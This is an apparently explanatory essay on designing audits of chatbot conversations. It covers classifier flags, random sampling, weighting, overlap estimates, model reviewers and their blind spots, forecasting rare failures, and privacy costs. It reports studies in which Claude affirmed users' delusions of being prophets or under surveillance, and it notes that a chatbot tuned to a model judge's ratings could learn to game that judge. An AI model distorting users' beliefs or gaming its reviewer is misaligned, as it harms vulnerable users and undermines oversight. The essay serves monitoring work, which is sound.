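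For now, outsiders would see little of this information. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. Regulators would also have to set the definitions companies use, because otherwise a company could, without helping anyone, halve its total by narrowing its definition of a crisis.

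## How to divide a review budget between audit designs

A company can report how many people its chatbot has harmed only if someone finds the cases, and no company can pay people to read every conversation. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, 100 of them are seriously harmful, and the company can afford 10,000 human reviews a week. At five minutes each, those reviews take about 830 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people.

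If the readers pick conversations at random, they will find an average of 0.1 harmful ones a week, and none in nine weeks out of ten. The same 10,000 readings can uncover dozens of cases if the company selects the conversations better, but every selection method misses some kinds of harm, so the company needs more than one method.

### Reading what a classifier flags

Suppose the company has a classifier that scans every conversation, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Each week it flags 80 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore

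80 / (80 + 10,000) = 0.8%

or about one real case in every 126 flags. In general, if p is the prevalence of the harm, s the share of harmful conversations the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags,

positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is as small as 1 in 100,000, reducing the false alarm rate f improves the positive predictive value far more than increasing s does. Even a classifier that caught every harmful conversation would have a positive predictive value of only 1%.

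| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Flags per week | Positive predictive value | Real cases found with 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,080 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 10,080 | 0.8% | 79 |
| 0.01% | 1,080 | 7.4% | 80, with 8,920 readings left over |

Hospitals would consider a positive predictive value of 0.8% far too low. Some of the studies that Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues reviewed rate a trigger as medium to good if its value is above 20%. But reading these flags is still about 800 times as productive as reading at random. The company also has to measure the value on its own users. Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, found that the same hospital trigger, a dose of naloxone, had a positive predictive value of 20% in one study and 91% in another.

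Reviewers can find some harms without a classifier or much human reading. A text search can find nearly every case where a chatbot falsely claims to have alerted its maker, much as Austin's cameras recorded every car that passed a stopped school bus.

### A mixed budget

The company would find about 79 of the 100 harmful conversations if it used all 10,000 readings on flagged conversations. It would learn nothing about the 20 that the classifier misses, or about any harm the classifier wasn't designed to detect. Suppose instead that the company divides the readings among flagged conversations, randomly chosen unflagged ones and user reports, and that one in 50 user reports is real.

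| What people read | Readings | Real cases found | Hours of reading per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 7,000 | 56 | 10 |
| Random unflagged conversations | 2,000 | 0.004 | about 42,000 |
| User reports | 1,000 | 20 | 4 |

If users are equally likely to report a case whether or not the classifier flags it, about 11 cases will turn up in both the reported and the flagged conversations, leaving 64 different ones. Reviewers with the mixed budget will therefore find about 15 fewer cases a week than if they read only flags. This loss matters because each of those cases involves a person the company might have helped.

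User reports are the cheapest source of cases, but the company can't get more just by hiring more readers. The reports can also describe harm that nobody at the company has thought of, which is why Dai and colleagues want standing channels for them.

Random reading looks like a waste of money in this table, and a manager who judged each method by the cases it found would cut it first. But its purpose is to detect problems that are fairly common and that the classifier ignores. Suppose an update makes the chatbot give dangerously wrong advice about a common medicine in one conversation out of 500. The classifier looks for signs of a mental health crisis, so it flags none of these conversations, and users don't know the advice is wrong, so they don't report it. The chance that 2,000 random readings include at least one is

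1 − (1 − 1/500)^2,000 = 98%

The company would probably discover a problem that affects 20,000 conversations a week within a week, as long as its readers know enough about medicine to recognize it. The chance of finding it would be 86% with 1,000 random readings and over 99.9% with 4,000. The company can therefore set the number of random readings by deciding how small a problem it wants to notice and how quickly. If a problem affects one conversation in 10,000, 2,000 readings a week have only an 18% chance of including it in a given week, and it would take about 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance.

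Finding no harm in the random sample does not rule out a large number of harmful conversations. By the rule of three, reading 2,000 conversations and finding no harm is still compatible with harm in up to 0.15% of unflagged conversations, or 15,000 a week. Even after a full year of finding none, the upper bound would be almost 300 a week, while the true number in this example is 20.

### Weighting each find

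The company can't estimate the total number of harmful conversations by adding up what its readers find, because it gave some conversations a much better chance of selection than others. To correct for this, it weights each find by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated total = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all harmful conversations found

Reviewers check 7,000 of the 10,080 flagged conversations. Each flagged conversation has a 69% chance of selection, so each harmful one they find counts as 1.44 in the estimate, and the 56 they find represent about 80. An unflagged conversation has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, so a single harmful one found in that group counts as about 5,000.

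This method's estimate is right on average but misleading in any given week. In 249 weeks out of 250, readers find no harmful conversations in the unflagged sample, and the estimate is about 80, which is too low. About once in five years they find one, and the estimate jumps to more than 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged part alone then runs from about 130 to 28,000. The company shouldn't announce 5,000 victims on that evidence, but it should immediately search for similar conversations.

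The company can get a steadier estimate by reading more of the unflagged conversations that are most likely to be harmful. Suppose the classifier gives every conversation a score, and the 100,000 that came closest to being flagged include 15 of the 20 it missed. If the company moves 1,000 of its random readings to this group, it will find about eight missed cases a year, each with a weight of 100. The same 1,000 readings spread over all unflagged conversations would find about one every ten years. The other 1,000 random readings should stay spread over all unflagged conversations, because the classifier may give an unforeseen problem a very low score.

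User reports don't fit into this calculation because nobody knows how likely a harmed user is to send one. As with appeals against moderation decisions, the company can count the real cases among the reports but can't use that count to estimate the total.

Weighting can change a result a great deal. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tests a model that judged whether chatbot conversations had completed the user's task. The researchers drew 300 conversations equally from those the model had labeled completed, partly completed and not completed, so that the rare labels were well represented. Two people then judged the conversations without seeing the labels. One agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. When the researchers weighted the sample to match the whole collection of 4.8 million conversations, estimated agreement rose to 72% for the first person and 81% for the second, reversing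 which of them agreed with the model more often.

Many audits leave out unflagged cases. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses a classifier to study whether users accept, check or challenge what a chatbot tells them. One person labeled 650 cases without seeing the classifier's labels, which gives a rough estimate of how often those labels are right. But the paper acknowledges that the audit did not sample rejected cases in a way that would show how many the classifier missed. Similarly, a company that checks only flagged cases can measure its positive predictive value precisely without knowing what share of the harm it catches.

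### Estimating the total from overlap

If a company uses two methods separately to look for the same harm, it can estimate how much of that harm both missed. Biologists count fish with the same idea. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that in one week readers find 60 harmful conversations among the flags and 20 among the user reports, and 12 of them are the same. Twelve of the 20 reported cases, or 60%, had also turned up among the flags. If reading flags finds 60% of all harmful conversations, the 60 it found imply a total of 100:

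estimated total = (60 × 20) / 12 = 100

Readers found 68 different conversations out of an estimated total of 100, so about 32 remain undiscovered. With an overlap of only 12 cases, chance can change the estimate considerably. If 9 cases were shared, the estimated total would be 133, and if 15 were shared, it would be 80. Combining the counts from several weeks makes the estimate more stable.

More weeks don't help if both methods miss the same people. Suppose there are 200 harmful conversations, and half are with quiet users who never say anything the classifier would flag and never report anything. The two methods would still find 60 and 20 of the other 100, with 12 found by both, and the company would still estimate a total of 100. It would get the same estimate if there were 10,000 quiet users. This is a serious weakness, because someone who cheerfully believes a chatbot's account of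 their special mission is unlikely to trigger the classifier or complain.

The estimate can also be too high. If a flag makes the chatbot respond more carefully, users may complain mostly about conversations the classifier missed, and few cases would then be shared. With only four shared cases, for example, the estimate would be 300.

An overlap estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If readers have found 68 cases and the estimate is 300, the company has good reason to think it is missing many. An estimate of 70 would be much weaker evidence that the readers have found nearly all of them.

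### Reading people's histories

The budget so far treats each conversation separately, but the 100 harmful conversations may belong to 100 people or to far fewer. Suppose the service has two million users who each have five conversations a week, and 25 of them have four harmful conversations each. The classifier will flag at least two conversations for about 24 of those 25. If false alarms occur independently, only about 20 other users will get two or more flags in the same week.

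The company could therefore list 44 users, more than half of whom are in serious trouble, and read everything they wrote that week in about 220 readings. With the same classifier, the positive predictive value rises from 0.8% for a single flag to 55% for an account with repeated flags. It would make sense to use the first 220 of the 7,000 flagged readings this way.

In practice the value would be lower, because false alarms also cluster: a novelist working on a thriller may set off the classifier every day. Reading the whole history helps here too, since a reader who sees five drafts of the same chapter will quickly understand why the novelist was flagged. If the harmful conversations belong to 100 different people, the list will contain hardly any of those people, so the company still has to read single flags.

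Some of the random readings should also cover whole histories. Instead of reading 2,000 unrelated conversations, reviewers could read a full week of conversations from each of 400 people. They would have a 55% chance of noticing a problem that affects one user in 500, whereas reading unrelated conversations gives them a 98% chance of noticing a problem visible in one conversation out of 500. But they might recognize a growing dependence or delusion that no single conversation reveals. A company that can't choose between the two designs could alternate them from week to week.

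Sampling people also avoids exaggerating heavy users' share of the population. If readers draw conversations at random, someone who has 50 a week is ten times as likely to appear as someone who has five. That helps readers find heavy users, but to estimate what share of people a problem affects, the company has to weight each person drawn this way by one divided by the number of conversations they had.

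### Models as first readers

A company can have a language model read far more conversations than people could. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone could extract private information from Clio's output, describes how Clio works. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats. A model then summarizes each remaining group, and another model grades the summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

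Clio can reveal kinds of use that nobody at Anthropic thought to look for, but its rule of discarding small groups can hide rare harm. If the 100 harmful conversations fall into five kinds of 20 each, the rule discards all five groups. Even if all 100 are alike, running the tool on a tenth of the week's conversations leaves a group of about ten, which the rule also discards. The rule protects privacy, since a summary of three people's chats could identify them. A company that relies on such a tool needs another way to find harm to small groups.

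Anthropic later used Clio to look for a specific kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgments or take actions that don't reflect their own values. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

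The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that they were prophets or the targets of organized surveillance, with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, the user appeared to have done something that wasn't true to their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and regretting it.

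At the rate of 0.076%, the chatbot in the budget example would have 7,600 such conversations a week, which would use up three-quarters of the human readings. Automated reading can therefore produce a list too long for people to check. One way to narrow the list is by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

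The study also shows why user feedback can't replace this kind of search. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had adopted Claude's moral judgments or acted on its advice in ways that weren't true to their own values, often with signs of regret. A company that used thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations to read would therefore miss many users who still held false beliefs.

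Sharma and colleagues checked both models against human labels. The cheaper model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so at least one in ten never reached the stronger model. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test for rare severe cases, because on ordinary traffic a program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass easily while missing every severe one. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. For privacy reasons, they also examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether the 0.076% came from many users or from a few who returned every day.

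### How well models agree with human reviewers

Several studies from 2026 compare model and human reviews of mental health conversations. They mostly report Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of patients with psychosis and collected replies from four chatbots. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Two people answered the questions, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. The best model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 with the settled answers, and two others had 0.68 and 0.56. A majority vote of the three had 0.74, so adding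 two weaker reviewers did not improve on the best one.

On real exchanges with companion chatbots, model reviewers can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), two of the researchers labeled 300 exchanges with a kappa of 0.66, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.70 against one of them and 0.59 against the other. Despite these overall scores, Gemini often mistook a chatbot's agreement with a user's belief for emotional validation, and it caught only 46% of the cases of agreement that one of the researchers had identified. A reviewer looking for delusions has to distinguish the two, because telling someone that their fear is understandable is very different from telling them that the government really is following them.

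Model reviewers also raise false alarms that experts would dismiss. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings of conversations about suicide risk with those of clinicians. In the most common kind of disagreement, about a fifth of the total, GPT-4o's rating was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice. When a model reads conversations first, a false alarm is better than a missed harm because a person can correct it afterward. But if the company trained its chatbot to get good ratings from GPT-4o, the chatbot might learn to avoid what clinicians recommend.

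The way researchers select test conversations can hide the harms that models miss. *AICompanionBench* (2026) used six models to screen 8,666 companion chatbot conversations, and a person reviewed only those that at least four of the models had labeled unsafe. On the 2,123 conversations that remained after some cleaning, the models and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.59. This process excluded any harmful conversation that all six models had labeled safe.

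These tests are all too small to establish the low false alarm rate that the budget example assumes. Reese and colleagues had 448 judgments, and a model reviewer that raised no false alarms in 448 harmless cases could still wrongly flag 0.67% of harmless conversations, or 67,000 a week. The company can measure false alarms on its own traffic. When harm is this rare, nearly every flag is false, so the share of conversations flagged is almost exactly the false alarm rate. Comparisons with experts are most useful for measuring the share of harm the reviewer catches, which is much harder.

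Model reviewers as accurate as those in these studies could still make the budget much more effective by rereading the flags. Suppose a stronger model rereads all 10,080, keeps 90% of the real cases and rejects 95% of the false alarms. That leaves about 570 flags, including 72 real cases, and people can check them all. They would find more cases than with the 7,000 flagged readings in the mixed budget and have more than 6,400 readings left. They could use some of those to check the rejected flags, which still contain eight real cases. Reading 1,000 rejected flags each week would turn up nearly one real case a week, enough to notice within a few months if the stronger model was rejecting more than it should.

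### Forecasting from near misses

A conversation that ended harmlessly may still contain evidence of danger, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each message, then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of messages increases.

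They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink in size by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, a reduction in size of one third. Another one-third reduction gives −3.1, which predicts a 4.6% chance for the riskiest message in 10,000. The next two steps predict 13% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 26% for the riskiest in a million. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test instead of relying on two points.

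Most of the tests concerned requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When the method used 900 messages to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise, but reviewers who found no problems in 900 ordinary answers would learn almost nothing about the risk among 90,000. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

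In the budget example, the company could take a few thousand conversations, have the chatbot answer the last message in each 100 times, and have a model check the answers. This would use computing power instead of human readings and could reveal danger before anyone is hurt. But the forecast assumes that future messages will resemble the ones tested, and they may not if the product attracts new kinds of users. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of messages in the sample. And the method predicts what the chatbot will say, not how it will affect the reader, so it can't replace looking for people who have already been harmed.

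### Privacy, strain and cost

For every harmful conversation that readers find among flagged conversations, they read about 125 in which nothing was seriously wrong. Many of those users will have confided something about suicide, illness or abuse, because the classifier looks for those topics. The loss of privacy therefore falls mostly on the people with the most to lose. Reading a random sample spreads the loss more evenly. Someone who has five conversations a week would have about a 5% chance per year of having one read. Reading conversations that users report intrudes least, since those users have asked someone to look.

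People already read chatbot conversations on a large scale to improve the models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. This work is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses software to remove personal information, but it acknowledges that the software can miss details. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

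The contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may include where the person lives. This summary would be very useful to a reviewer looking for harm because it gives the history that a single conversation lacks, but it also makes the user much easier to identify. But if the software removes personal details, such as the name of a medicine or a relative, the reviewer may no longer be able to tell whether the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

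People who volunteer to let strangers read their chats probably differ from those who don't, so results from volunteers alone wouldn't apply to everyone. A better compromise is to tell all users plainly that people may read a small random sample of chats, and to let a few trained employees see full histories only after repeated flags or a report. Telling users may also be a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data has the duty to inform them.

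Reading flagged conversations is also hard on the readers. Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one of Meta's longtime moderation contractors in Africa has been called a "sweatshop" over its treatment of poorly paid staff. Readers who see 125 false alarms for every real case may start to expect false alarms and miss the real one. The company can test for this by adding 100 known harmful conversations to the queue and counting how many the readers recognize. If they recognize 80, it should assume that they are missing about a fifth of the new harmful conversations.

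These problems and the cost of staff give companies strong reasons to let models do more of the work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year. Meta says its newer AI systems make fewer mistakes than people on average. Harrison Dupré reports that employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some of the remaining teams have only half their former staff.

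Both accounts could be true, because an average over all languages mostly reflects the largest ones. A company that replaces its readers with models should keep enough people to check each language separately. If 0.5% of the conversations in the budget example are in Slovak, the 2,000 random readings will include about ten. To have a 95% chance of noticing a problem that affects one Slovak conversation in 100, the company would have to read about 300 Slovak conversations, which is 3% of its weekly budget.
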